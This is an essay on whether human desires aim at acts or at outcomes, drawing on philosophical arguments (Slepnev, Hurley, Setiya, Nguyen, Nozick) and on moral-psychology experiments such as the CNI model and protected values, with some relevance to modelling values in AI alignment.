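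Slepnev also considers the objection that evolution built people to achieve things. He replies that human wishes don't match what evolution selects for, which is having descendants. They are a jumble of rules of thumb with culture on top, and wishes for results come from the same jumble. When a commenter listed benefits of climbing, such as fitness, stories to tell at parties and a new self-image, Slepnev answered that these may be part of how the wish to climb came about. This seems right, because a benefit can explain why someone has a wish without being what she wishes for. People probably like sweet food because sugar helped their ancestors survive, but someone who puts sweetener in her tea wants the sweet taste rather than calories.

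### The sceptics' case

The quickest reply to Slepnev is that "I climb the mountain" describes an outcome too. One commenter wrote that wanting something generally means wishing for something to be true. Another wrote that consequentialism puts no limits on what a person may want. A consequentialist who wants to climb the mountain on foot can turn down a lift to the top because it doesn't give her what she wants.

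Treating a wish to do something as a wish for an outcome is consequentialising again, applied to desires instead of moral rules. It works only if outcomes include how they came about. The commenter who had started from truth later withdrew part of the argument, conceding that although statements can describe both acts and their consequences, an act is not a consequence of itself. A person could therefore care about the act as well as what follows from it.

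Other sceptics pointed to more ordinary outcomes. One recalled that at twelve they simply wanted to reach the top, but said they now hike for a break from work, light exercise, company, time in nature and a sense of accomplishment. These are all consequences, and the commenter had weighed them against the downsides when deciding whether to hike that summer.

The commenter who doubted that human desires have any non-consequentialist parts made a more testable claim, that a sudden wish to go climbing is a quick estimate that climbing would be enjoyable. On this view, if the commenter learned that an hour's run would be more enjoyable, they would want to run instead. Someone may likewise want to play with an old teddy bear out of nostalgia, until he remembers that he hasn't enjoyed it in years.

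The fact that people drop activities that stop being fun doesn't show that they did them for the fun. Two friends may stop dancing when the music ends, although they weren't dancing in order to hear the music. Enjoyment could likewise be a condition for wanting to climb rather than the purpose of climbing. The evidence that people climb for enjoyment would be stronger if they also switched when climbing was as enjoyable as ever but something else became slightly more so. Some climbers probably would, but most people don't think that the prospect of a more enjoyable afternoon is reason enough to break a promise.

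The same commenter argued that real values have too many exceptions to be rules. For example, the commenter wants to have really solved hard problems, not to have taken chemicals that give the same feeling. That sounds like a rule that experiences must be real, but the commenter would happily play a game in a simulated world with no memory of the real one, and would prefer the enemies in a shooting game not to feel real pain. How much reality matters depends on mood, other preferences and much else, so describing this value as a rule leaves most of it out. The commenter thinks the same is true of "do not lie" and "respect this person's wishes".

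A simple outcome such as "more enjoyment" describes someone who wants real problems on some days and simulated ones on others no better than a simple rule does. An exception doesn't turn a rule into a wish for a result. A seller whose rule against lying has a finite weight will lie to a gunman, but she may still care about the lie itself.

Slepnev conceded that one can probably translate every wish into a wish about consequences. But he added that one can just as well translate them all into wishes about acts, so that a wish to be rich becomes a wish to do whatever makes money. If both translations are always possible, neither shows what people want. He said the matter still felt fuzzy to him and he wasn't sure who was right.

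The two translations fail for different wishes, though. A mother who wants her sick child to recover might say she wants to cure him. If he gets well on his own, she has what she wanted without having done anything. Someone who wants to climb a mountain does not get what she wanted if a friend climbs it for her. We can therefore ask whether any given wish would be satisfied if the result came about without the person's effort. The answer differs from wish to wish, even though the translations always exist.

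### Wanting to walk and wanting it to be true that one walks

Many philosophers treat every desire as an attitude to a statement, such as "the lights are on". If the lights are off, someone who believes the statement should change their mind, while someone who wants it to be true should turn them on. Many desires don't look like attitudes to statements. People want apples, motorbikes and friends, and they want to do things. Hurley quotes the philosopher Wayne Sumner on a "simple trick" for restating such desires. Wanting a book becomes wanting to own or read it, and then wanting the statement "I own this book" to be true. Wanting to walk becomes wanting "I go for a walk" to be true.

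Hurley breaks the route from here to an outcome-based view of all action into three claims:

- People's beliefs and desires supply their reasons for acting.
- We can rewrite any desire as a desire that some statement be true.
- The rewritten version doesn't distort anything important about the desire, such as its aim.

If all three are true, every act aims at an outcome, which is that some statement be true. But being able to rewrite a desire this way is not evidence that the rewriting is faithful. Someone who goes for a walk does make "I go for a walk" true, but on Hurley's view she wants to walk, and the truth of the statement merely follows from her walking. Defenders say the rewriting gives all desires one form, makes them easy to compare with beliefs and lets us apply powerful formal tools. These are good reasons for a modeller to use it, but they are little evidence that it describes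 people's desires accurately.

Hurley's objection that consequentialising replaces a person's reasons applies to desires too. Suppose the car seller wants it to be true that she tells the buyer about the gearbox. She could achieve this by convincing herself that he will sue her if she doesn't, so that she tells him out of fear. But if she wants to tell him because he is entitled to know, she already has a reason, and replacing it with one more likely to make her tell him would be no improvement.

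One could reply by adding the reason to the statement, so that she wants it to be true that she tells him because he is entitled to know. It is hard to imagine a choice that would show which description is correct. Hurley's argument therefore doesn't prove that some desires are about acts, but it does show that the sceptics need more than a grammatical rewording to prove that none are.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a related criticism of the idea that AI systems can learn what people value by inferring their preferences. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the person's reasons, which often involve concepts like honesty, helpfulness or health that both describe and evaluate. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act helped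 her do it.

This matters for Slepnev's third case. Suppose a man asks before borrowing his flatmate's bicycle and never moves her furniture. We can't tell from these preferences alone whether he would open a letter addressed to her, but we can guess if we know that he is trying to respect her wishes. A utility function that fits his past choices may mispredict what he would do with the letter unless it somehow includes that aim.

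Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some values may have no common measure. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Her preferences may leave the two options unranked. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person first judges the options separately by each of her values, then weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can, and then chooses, perhaps with some options still unranked. She may skip steps when she acts from habit.

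This model fits both Slepnev's complaint that rewriting wishes as outcomes loses something and the sceptics' complaint that rules are too crude. It leaves open whether desires are ultimately about outcomes, because the separate judgements can be about acts, outcomes or both.

### Activities without an end point

Play raises a different problem for the view that wishes are about end states, because play may not have an end state. Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, calls an activity *telic* if it aims at a point at which it is complete. Walking home is telic, because it is complete when one gets home. Going for a walk, spending time with friends and living a decent life are *atelic*, because a person can stop doing them but can't complete them.

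Setiya uses the distinction to explain why successful people can feel that their lives are empty. Someone who cares mainly about projects spends her time finishing them, and each success removes something that gave her life meaning. He gives the example of a scientist who solves one problem after another and wonders what the point is. Living forever wouldn't help her, because it would only bring more problems to solve. His remedy is to value atelic activities as well.

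If the scientist comes to enjoy doing science as such, she wants something other than a final state. She may still want an outcome in the wide sense, because a utility function over histories can add a point for every hour of research, whatever the final state.

The distinction also doesn't fully match the one between acts and outcomes. Setiya counts reaching a summit as telic, and climbing a particular mountain also has an end point, yet Slepnev's climber won't accept a lift to the top. People also go for walks, which have no end point, to get their energy back. Setiya agrees in MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* that most activities fit both descriptions. He still writes philosophy articles, but tries to care about doing philosophy and not just about finishing the article. Whether someone wants the act or the outcome depends on what they value in the activity, which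 was the original question.

*Against Seizing the Day* argues that activities complete in themselves are not enough to make a life meaningful. Its alternative includes activities that aim at a value one can realise at every moment but never complete. Respecting a friend's wishes seems to fit this description better than a pleasant walk does. So does the car seller's honesty, because being honest in today's sale doesn't complete the aim of being honest.

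### Playing to win without wanting to win

Games do have an end point, and players try hard to reach it, but Nguyen argues in *Games and the art of agency* that many of them don't really want to. He starts from Bernard Suits's idea that playing a game means voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Basketball players who just wanted the ball to go through the hoop could come back after hours with a ladder, and marathon runners who just wanted to reach the finish could take a taxi. Rock climbing is also a game in this sense, since the climber takes on the obstacle in order to try to get past it.

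Nguyen calls people who play in order to win, or to get what winning brings, *achievement players*. A *striving player* takes up an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen used to play racquetball with his wife, and they were evenly matched. If a professional had offered free lessons to him alone, an achievement player in his place should have accepted, but he could sensibly have refused, because the lessons would have spoiled the games. In the party game Bag on Your Head, everyone stumbles around with a paper bag on their head, trying to pull off the others' bags. The last person with a bag on wins, and the best part is watching how long she takes to notice. The game is fun only if people try to win, but it would make no sense to play it for the victory.

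A striving player also has to forget, for a while, why she is playing. Nguyen describes a ten-year-old who enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he kept giving his father money to prolong the game. A player who always remembered that winning was only a pretext would put off winning in the same way. So we can't tell what a striving player ultimately wants by watching her in the middle of a game, because she competes just like someone who cares about the result. The difference appears only in what she does before and after, such as whether she takes the lessons.

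The philosopher Camp objects that temporary goals of this sort are common outside games, since people regularly take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or to meet others. Nguyen replies in *Games Unlike Life* that games are special in how they control which reasons carry over between the game and ordinary life. If Camp is right, even more of what looks like pursuing a goal may be done for the sake of the activity.

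A striving player need not value the struggle in itself. Nguyen and his wife played for their health as well as for enjoyment, and he allows that people may run marathons only to get fit. Taking the taxi would defeat that purpose too. Striving play shows that the apparent goal can be the wrong one to put in the utility function, but the right goal may still be an outcome.

### The experience machine

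If climbers don't want to be at the top, perhaps they want the experience of climbing. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked. She would think she was making a friend or writing a great novel while she floated in a tank. Nozick thought we would have reasons to refuse, one of which is that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

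Slepnev thinks consequentialism leads towards the machine because it treats a person as someone who receives things from the universe. On this view, an hour on a mountain, an hour in the sea and an hour in the machine are alternative things she could receive, and she hardly needs a body or a brain except to enjoy them. A sceptic replied that having a body that does things can be one of the outcomes she values.

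Refusing to enter the experience machine is evidence against the view that people want only pleasant experiences, but a person can refuse and still care only about outcomes. A father may refuse because nobody else would look after his children, and a doctor may refuse because she wants her patients to actually recover. To find out whether they also want to look after these people themselves, one would have to ask if they would still refuse when promised that the children and patients would do equally well without them.

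People may also refuse because they are attached to the life they have, a tendency psychologists call *status quo bias*. Researchers can check for this by reversing the question. Suppose you learn that you have been in the machine all along, and that you can stay or wake up to a real life you know nothing about. If people would refuse both to enter and to leave, a preference for the familiar could explain both answers. They might still care about reality, though, because leaving would mean giving up all their plans and everyone they believe they know. It would be fairer to ask them to choose between two unfamiliar lives, one real and one simulated, that would feel equally good.

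### Substitutes for the climb

Slepnev's mountain example suggests a more direct test, offering a climber substitutes for the climb and seeing which she accepts. She could have a lift to the top, a lift with a false memory of having climbed, or a simulated climb in the valley that feels completely real. If she chose the false memory or the simulation, she would forget having chosen it.

| What she wants | A lift | A lift and a false memory | A simulated climb |
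|---|---|---|---|
| To be at the top | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| To remember a climb | refuses | accepts | accepts |
| To experience climbing | refuses | refuses | accepts |
| To climb | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The hiker who wants exercise as well as the experience would also refuse all three, so the simulation would have to make her fitter too. If she still refuses when it provides every benefit she can think of, her wish to climb is probably not a wish for any of those benefits. But someone who wants "I climb the mountain" to be true would also refuse, because that outcome occurs only if she climbs, and no substitute can provide it.

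Some of these wishes differ in whether people would trade one instance for two. If the climber simply likes climbing, she may well give up today's climb for two equally good ones next month. She wants the activity and not its results, but she treats it as something to have more of, as people treat money. Honesty often works differently, since many people would not lie today to avoid lying twice next month. Respect for others seems closer to honesty than to climbing, since it would be odd to read one friend's diary out of respect for the privacy of two others.

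If this is right, Slepnev's examples differ in kind. His wishes to climb a mountain and to play are good evidence that people care about histories as well as end states, and a utility function that counts hours of climbing or play may describe these wishes well. His wish to respect other people is better evidence of a rule. A ranking of outcomes can reproduce that rule too if the ranking depends on who is acting and when, so the offer can't rule out every outcome-based description, only show how unusual the outcomes would have to be.

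Refusals also have other possible explanations. The climber may doubt that the simulation would work, or want to look like a serious mountaineer. A sceptic may suggest that the thought of being fooled upsets her, and that she refuses to avoid this feeling. If so, she should be glad to take a pill that makes the thought pleasant and then enter the simulation. If she refuses the pill too, the sceptic can say that the thought of the pill also upsets her, but an explanation that fits every possible refusal no longer predicts anything.

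People's behavior on real mountains is more reliable evidence than their answers about imaginary machines, but it is harder to interpret. Some people walk up a mountain when they could take a cable car, so they evidently want more than the view from the top. But they also get exercise, company and something to be proud of, which they wouldn't get from riding the cable car.

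## Experiments on how people weigh rules against outcomes

Psychologists usually use written dilemmas to study how people weigh rules against outcomes, because this lets them decide exactly what each option leads to. The best known is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the *switch* version, someone can send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the *footbridge* version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Researchers call the choice to act "utilitarian", because it saves more lives, and the choice not to act "deontological", because it respects the rule against killing.

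Variant A of the car sale has the same structure, with one lie preventing five. We can't infer the seller's motive from her choice in this one case. If she lies, she may care a great deal about the five buyers, or she may just not mind lying. If she refuses, she may object to lying, or she may prefer to stay out of other people's affairs.

Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, give the example of psychopathy. People who score high on it are more willing than others to sacrifice one person to save five. This is probably because they care less about doing harm, not because they care more about strangers' welfare.

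### Separating the influences

In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted a method from memory research called *process dissociation*. The method, which *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* also uses, compares cases where two influences favour the same response with cases where they conflict. In *incongruent* dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, as in the trolley problem. In *congruent* dilemmas, it doesn't. If U is the probability that a response follows the consequences, and D is the probability that someone who doesn't follow them refuses to do harm, then

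P(accepts the harm, incongruent) = U + (1 − U)(1 − D)

P(accepts the harm, congruent) = (1 − U)(1 − D)

Suppose two people each accept the harm in 60 per cent of incongruent dilemmas, but the first accepts it in 20 per cent of congruent ones and the second in 50 per cent. Subtracting the congruent rate from the incongruent rate gives a U of 0.4 for the first person and 0.1 for the second. D is then about 0.67 for the first and 0.44 for the second. The first person is both more concerned about consequences and more reluctant to do harm, but the two would look the same if tested only on the trolley problem.

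In all these dilemmas the rule forbids acting, so people who dislike getting involved look like people who follow the rule. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017) introduced the *CNI model*, which adds dilemmas where a norm requires action. In one set of four, a hospital director's patient is a foreign student with a rare virus and an immune deficiency. In two versions, the only medication that would stop the virus from spreading would kill the student. In the other two, the student will die unless the director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment, which could spread the virus. In each pair, the virus kills children and old people in one version and only gives them stomach cramps in the other.

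The model describes each response as the end of a branching path. With probability C, the response follows the consequences. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. The probability of reaching the last branch and acting is

R = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

In a Chinese sample, *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction* found a C of 0.120, an N of 0.249 and an I of 0.451. R is then 0.880 × 0.751 × 0.549, or about 0.363, and the model gives these probabilities of acting:

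| The norm | Benefits of acting | Probability of acting | With these estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| forbids acting | greater than the costs | C + R | 48.3% |
| forbids acting | smaller than the costs | R | 36.3% |
| requires acting | greater than the costs | C + (1 − C)N + R | 70.2% |
| requires acting | smaller than the costs | (1 − C)N + R | 58.2% |

Better consequences raise the probability of acting by 12 percentage points under either norm, and this difference is C. Changing the norm changes the probability by about 22 points, which is (1 − C)N. The model would be wrong if consequences mattered much more under one norm than under the other, but it fitted this sample's data well.

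Process dissociation uses only the first two rows and would estimate D as 1 − (1 − N)(1 − I), or about 0.59. Someone who ignored norms completely but had an I of 0.59 would get the same D.

### What the estimates show

Gawronski and Ng's review covers 67 studies with 16,532 participants. Across studies, people with higher psychopathy scores are less sensitive to consequences (C) and to moral norms (N), and have a weaker general preference for inaction (I). In a Chinese sample, *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* found a lower N but no significant difference in C. Neither result suggests that people with high psychopathy scores who sacrifice one person to save five do so out of concern for the five.

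The model can also reveal influences that cancel out in the trolley problem. In four studies, people who considered it important to be a moral person were more sensitive to both consequences and norms. Sensitivity to consequences makes them more likely to pull the switch, while sensitivity to norms makes them less likely to, so researchers who only asked about the switch might have found no effect.

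Two of the studies that Gawronski and Ng review tested honesty. Participants tried to predict 70 coin flips and could lie about how often they were right. In one study, the three who reported the best scores each won 50 dollars. In the other, the researchers gave 10 cents to charity for every correct prediction a participant reported. People with a higher N lied less in both studies, like a car seller who refuses to lie even for a good cause. People with a higher C did not lie more when the money went to charity. But each lie in the charity study raised only 10 cents, so the study is weak evidence of what these people would do if much more were at stake.

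Sensitivity to norms is also fairly stable. When participants answered again a month later, their two scores correlated at 0.84 for N and 0.81 for C, but only 0.41 for I. General reluctance to act (I) may therefore depend more on circumstances, or the dilemmas may measure it badly.

Other results bear on where rules come from. Joshua Greene's *dual-process theory* holds that people reach utilitarian judgements by reasoning about costs and benefits, and deontological ones through automatic emotional reactions to causing harm. If so, people who reflect more should have a higher C, but there is no reason to expect a higher N. They score higher on both, and the link with N is stronger. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* also found that people follow norms more when they think about their reasons first. This is hard to explain if rules are only habits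 that people drop once they think. An aversion to harmful acts, like the one in the experiments with pretend violence, should instead raise I, as stress does, because it would discourage acting whatever the norm requires.

When people are asked whether they would do an act, rather than whether it is acceptable, their N is also lower and their I higher, while C stays about the same. Measuring which rules people endorse therefore gives only an approximate measure of which rules they follow.

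### Objections to the model

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that reluctance to act is not an alternative to following a rule, because someone who consistently applies the rule "First, do no harm" will avoid acting in every dilemma where acting could do harm. They cite an earlier finding that many people oppose a vaccine whose side effects cause half as many deaths as the disease it prevents. Even if these people only dislike acting, they still reject the option with the better results. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, largely accept this but reply that reluctance to act and rule-following still need separate measures, because someone who avoids all action will also fail to rescue people when a norm requires it.

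Baron and Goodwin also doubt that researchers can reverse a norm without changing anything else. In one dilemma, a surgeon can kill a patient to use his organs for others. In the reversed version, the surgeon can stop a colleague from doing so. The rule against killing is much stronger than the rule that one must prevent others from killing. Interfering with a colleague also has its own consequences, such as resentment or damage to the hospital's lines of authority. Gawronski and colleagues reply that the model captures the difference in strength through its I parameter. This addresses the strength of the norms but not the extra consequences.

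When Baron and Goodwin asked participants which option a rule favoured, many disagreed with the researchers' classification. The model's defenders answer that it describes patterns in responses, not what people think about, since someone can conform to a norm without having it in mind. This is a fair defence of the model as a description, but it limits what we can learn about desires from N. A seller who fears a lawsuit and one who respects the buyer could both have a high N. A later check of individual dilemmas supported the classification for all but one, about paying a ransom, which Gawronski and Ng recommend leaving out.

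In a second paper, Baron and Goodwin (2021) argue that the method depends on answers they call "perverse", which go against both the norm and the consequences. They suspect that people who give these answers have understood the dilemma differently. If so, psychopathy might affect how people read ambiguous dilemmas rather than how much they care about norms. Gawronski and Ng reject the word "perverse" but concede a technical problem. If someone always follows the consequences, C is 1 and no answers are left for estimating N and I.

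The order of the branches is arbitrary too. If the path starts with the norm instead of the consequences, the probabilities in the table stay the same, but N falls from 0.249 to 0.219 and C rises from 0.120 to 0.154. Baron and Goodwin reported that such changes could reverse the conclusions. Gawronski and colleagues found that Baron and Goodwin had used a different model, and that the original results held when the order of C and N was switched. The CAN algorithm doesn't depend on the order because it uses the simple differences, here 0.12 for consequences and 0.22 for norms, plus the overall rate of acting. *CAN Algorithm* also points out that the original 24 dilemmas are too few for reliable estimates about individuals. According to *To kill or not to kill*, a later version has 48.

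The data also can't distinguish between two formal models of a mixed agent. In the branching path, each response follows either the consequences or the norm, whereas a seller with an act value weighs both every time. Suppose a person gives acting a score of 0.13, then adds 0.25 if the consequences favour acting or subtracts 0.25 if they don't, and does the same with 0.46 for the norm. She acts with odds of e^score to 1, as in the models of habit. In the order of the table, she acts 48.0, 35.9, 69.8 and 58.4 per cent of the time, each within half a percentage point of the figure from the branching path. The estimates therefore show that norms and consequences both affect choices, but not how people combine them.

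### Values without a price

Varying how much is at stake can show whether people give a rule finite weight, and so break it when the stakes are high enough, or treat it as absolute. Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, argues that some people knowingly follow rules that lead to worse results, for example by preferring a harmful omission to a less harmful act. This shows that they give rules some weight, but not whether that weight is finite.

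In 1997, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied sacred values that people refuse to put a price on, and called them *protected values*. People who held one tended to think the amount of damage didn't matter, so destroying a small piece of forest was as wrong as destroying a large one. The seller with an infinite penalty for lying ignores quantity in the same way. People with protected values also tended to see them as duties about their own acts.

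But in 2000, Baron and Sarah Leshner reported that many participants abandoned these refusals after trying to think of a benefit large enough to justify an exception. Participants were also more willing to accept a violation when it was small or unlikely. This sensitivity to probability fits Huemer's proposal to weigh a rule by the probability of breaking it. The results fit a strict side constraint poorly, though participants who never changed their minds may have had one.

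Other experiments suggest why people might claim to have no price when they do. Also in 2000, Philip Tetlock and his colleagues had people judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the boy. But when he had to choose between the lives of two children, they thought better of him for taking a long time. Tetlock calls the first choice a *taboo trade-off* because it compares something sacred with money.

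An honest seller therefore has a reason not to be seen working out what a lie would be worth. She may appear to rule out lies before comparing her options even when she privately weighs them. Concern for image had a similar effect in the Bonn experiment on donations. People's statements about their protected values are better evidence of which rules they honour than of whether they use those rules to exclude options or weigh them against outcomes.

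### Testing trade-offs for consistency

In most dilemmas, participants must choose one extreme or the other. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) offered options in between in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. In their scenario, country A is certain to win a war against country B. Conventional fighting would kill only soldiers, while bombing would kill civilians but end the war sooner. In one example, 6 million soldiers will die if A doesn't bomb, and every million civilians killed would save 1.5 million soldiers, so killing 4 million civilians would save all the soldiers.

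In the study, 1,745 adults in the United States each judged what was morally right in 21 scenarios with different numbers. They judged each scenario twice, once when neither group had wanted the war, and once when either the civilians had supported it or the soldiers had volunteered.

The researchers then checked whether each person's answers satisfied the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, which economists use to test whether a set of choices is consistent. Suppose a participant refuses to kill 2 million civilians to save 6 million soldiers in one scenario, but chooses to kill 3 million civilians to save only 4 million soldiers in another. Assume she thinks that saving more people from either group is better.

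- From the first choice, sparing 2 million civilians is at least as right as saving 6 million soldiers, so it is more right than saving 4 million.
- From the second choice, saving 4 million soldiers is at least as right as sparing 3 million civilians, so it is more right than sparing 2 million.

These conclusions contradict each other. Someone who always maximises a single score that rises with both numbers never makes such a pair of choices. Conversely, if a finite set of choices contains no contradiction, either directly or through a chain of other choices, some utility function fits them all.

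People who answered at random would typically have had 61 violations out of a possible 152. When neither group had wanted the war, 71 per cent of participants had none. Coincidentally, 71 per cent also chose a compromise in at least one of their two rounds, killing some civilians to save some soldiers. Among those who compromised when neither group had wanted the war, 59 per cent had no violations and 92 per cent had seven or fewer. The researchers also simulated people who responded to the numbers as the participants did on average but made each choice independently, and these typically had 45 violations.

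The average answers fit a simple formula. With one of its parameters rounded to 2, the score of an option is

√(α × civilians spared) + √((1 − α) × soldiers saved)

where α is the weight on civilians. It was 0.61 when neither group had wanted the war. In the example with 6 million soldiers, the best option is then to spare about 2.0 million civilians and save about 2.9 million soldiers. When the soldiers had volunteered, α rose to 0.80, and the best option spares about 2.9 million civilians and saves 1.6 million soldiers. When the civilians had supported the war, α was 0.49, so the two groups counted about equally.

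The square roots matter for models with a fixed penalty for each violation. Suppose each civilian death counts as much as two soldiers' deaths. If killing a civilian saves more than two soldiers, A should bomb until all the soldiers are safe, and if it saves fewer than two, A shouldn't bomb at all. A compromise is never better than both extremes. Most participants compromised, as if each additional civilian death were worse than the one before. If people think about lies the same way, the seller's tenth lie should bother her more than her first, and a constant act value would be a poor model of her.

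A person can pass the test without weighing rules against outcomes. Someone who never kills a civilian passes, because she always maximises the number of civilians spared. Someone who always minimises deaths passes too. 367 participants chose the same extreme every time in both rounds, and we can't tell from the test whether they were weighing anything. Someone who automatically splits the difference can also pass, because sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers always maximises the product of the two numbers, so her choices never contradict each other. But participants on average did more than split the difference, since they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

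The test also doesn't separate rules from outcomes, because someone without any rule against killing might think that civilians' lives matter more. Participants judged what a country should do, so the experiment doesn't measure how they feel about killing someone themselves. Researchers could look for a rule by comparing the bombing with a case where the same numbers of people die in an epidemic. If participants accept fewer civilian deaths from bombs than from disease, the way people die matters to them too.

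Guzmán and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the mind has a system that weighs moral values without conscious reasoning and finds the option that is most right. They argue that to stay consistent by reasoning, a participant would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. But following a simple principle, such as splitting the difference, would make this unnecessary. They also think their results count against Greene, who had suggested that an emotional alarm forbids killing innocent people and can't be weighed against other values. Greene answered that his theory allows compromises. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues respond that no version of the theory explains why the compromises are so consistent. The frequency of compromises is good evidence against an absolute prohibition in these participants, but the consistency of their compromises is weaker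 evidence for a particular mental system, because several different procedures would produce it.

### Caring how a result comes about

Economists who study *procedural utility* ask whether people value how a result comes about as well as the result itself. In 2004, Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer brought together evidence that they do. Self-employed people tend to be more satisfied with their work than employees, even when incomes and working hours are similar. People in Swiss cantons with stronger rights to vote directly on policy also tend to be more satisfied with their lives. Better policies might explain this, but foreigners in the same cantons, who live under the same policies but can't vote, seem to benefit less.

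Comparing citizens with foreigners is useful because both groups experience many of the same results of government but differ in whether they take part in it. The sealed-envelope experiments on donations similarly tried to separate the act of giving from its effect. However, citizens and foreigners also differ in other ways, and people who start a business may have differed from employees before they started it.

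Even if the effect is real, it supports only part of the case for mixed agents. It suggests that people care about histories and not just end states. But someone who enjoys running her own business may want more independence overall, like the climber who would give up one climb for two, without having any rule about it. As with warm glow, she may also want it only for the feeling it gives her.

### When people think a rule may be broken

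Formal models usually define rules as a fixed list of forbidden acts, but people seem to judge exceptions more flexibly. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked participants when someone may jump a queue. Participants found it more acceptable when the person needed something that would take only a moment. Few of them can have learned a separate exception for every such case, so they seem to have considered what the queue is for and how much the others in it would lose.

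Levine and colleagues found in 2020 that people also consider what would happen if everyone did the same. In their example, a new fishing hook catches more fish, but the fish will die out if too many people use it. Participants judged one man's use of the hook less acceptable when many others wanted to use it too, even though his use alone would do no harm. This is close to the reasoning of *homo moralis*, except that the judgement depends on how many people are interested. By this reasoning, a car seller may conceal a trivial scratch if hardly any other sellers would want to, but not if they all would.

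*Contractualist Moral Cognition* discusses this reasoning, called *universalisation*, alongside other methods based on agreement. One is *virtual bargaining*, in which a person imagines what everyone affected would agree to. Levine and others have proposed combining such methods in a theory called *resource-rational contractualism*. On this view, the ideal answer is what people would agree to if they could negotiate. Because negotiating would take too long, people use rules as quick approximations, and reconsider them when a case is unusual or the stakes are high.

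If this is right, many rules work like the default policies, except that they store information about acceptable agreements rather than good choices. The seller doesn't need a precomputed threshold for every emergency. When the man with the gun asks where his wife is, she can see that no reasonable agreement about honesty would protect him. The theory predicts that she will also set aside her rule in harmless cases where everyone affected would consent, such as a surprise party. The theory has more difficulty explaining why someone keeps a promise to a person who has died, unless she imagines what he would have agreed to.

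Agreement can also create rules that depend on the past. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes Leda Cosmides and John Tooby's theory that people detect cheaters by reasoning from rules of the form "if you accept this benefit from me, you must meet my requirement". Under such a rule, a seller who has taken a buyer's money for a new gearbox owes the buyer that gearbox. People who reason this way take past events into account, although they may still work out the requirement afresh in each case.

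Participants in these experiments mostly judge whether someone else may break a rule. Many honest people would find it very hard to tell a lie that they would allow a stranger to tell.
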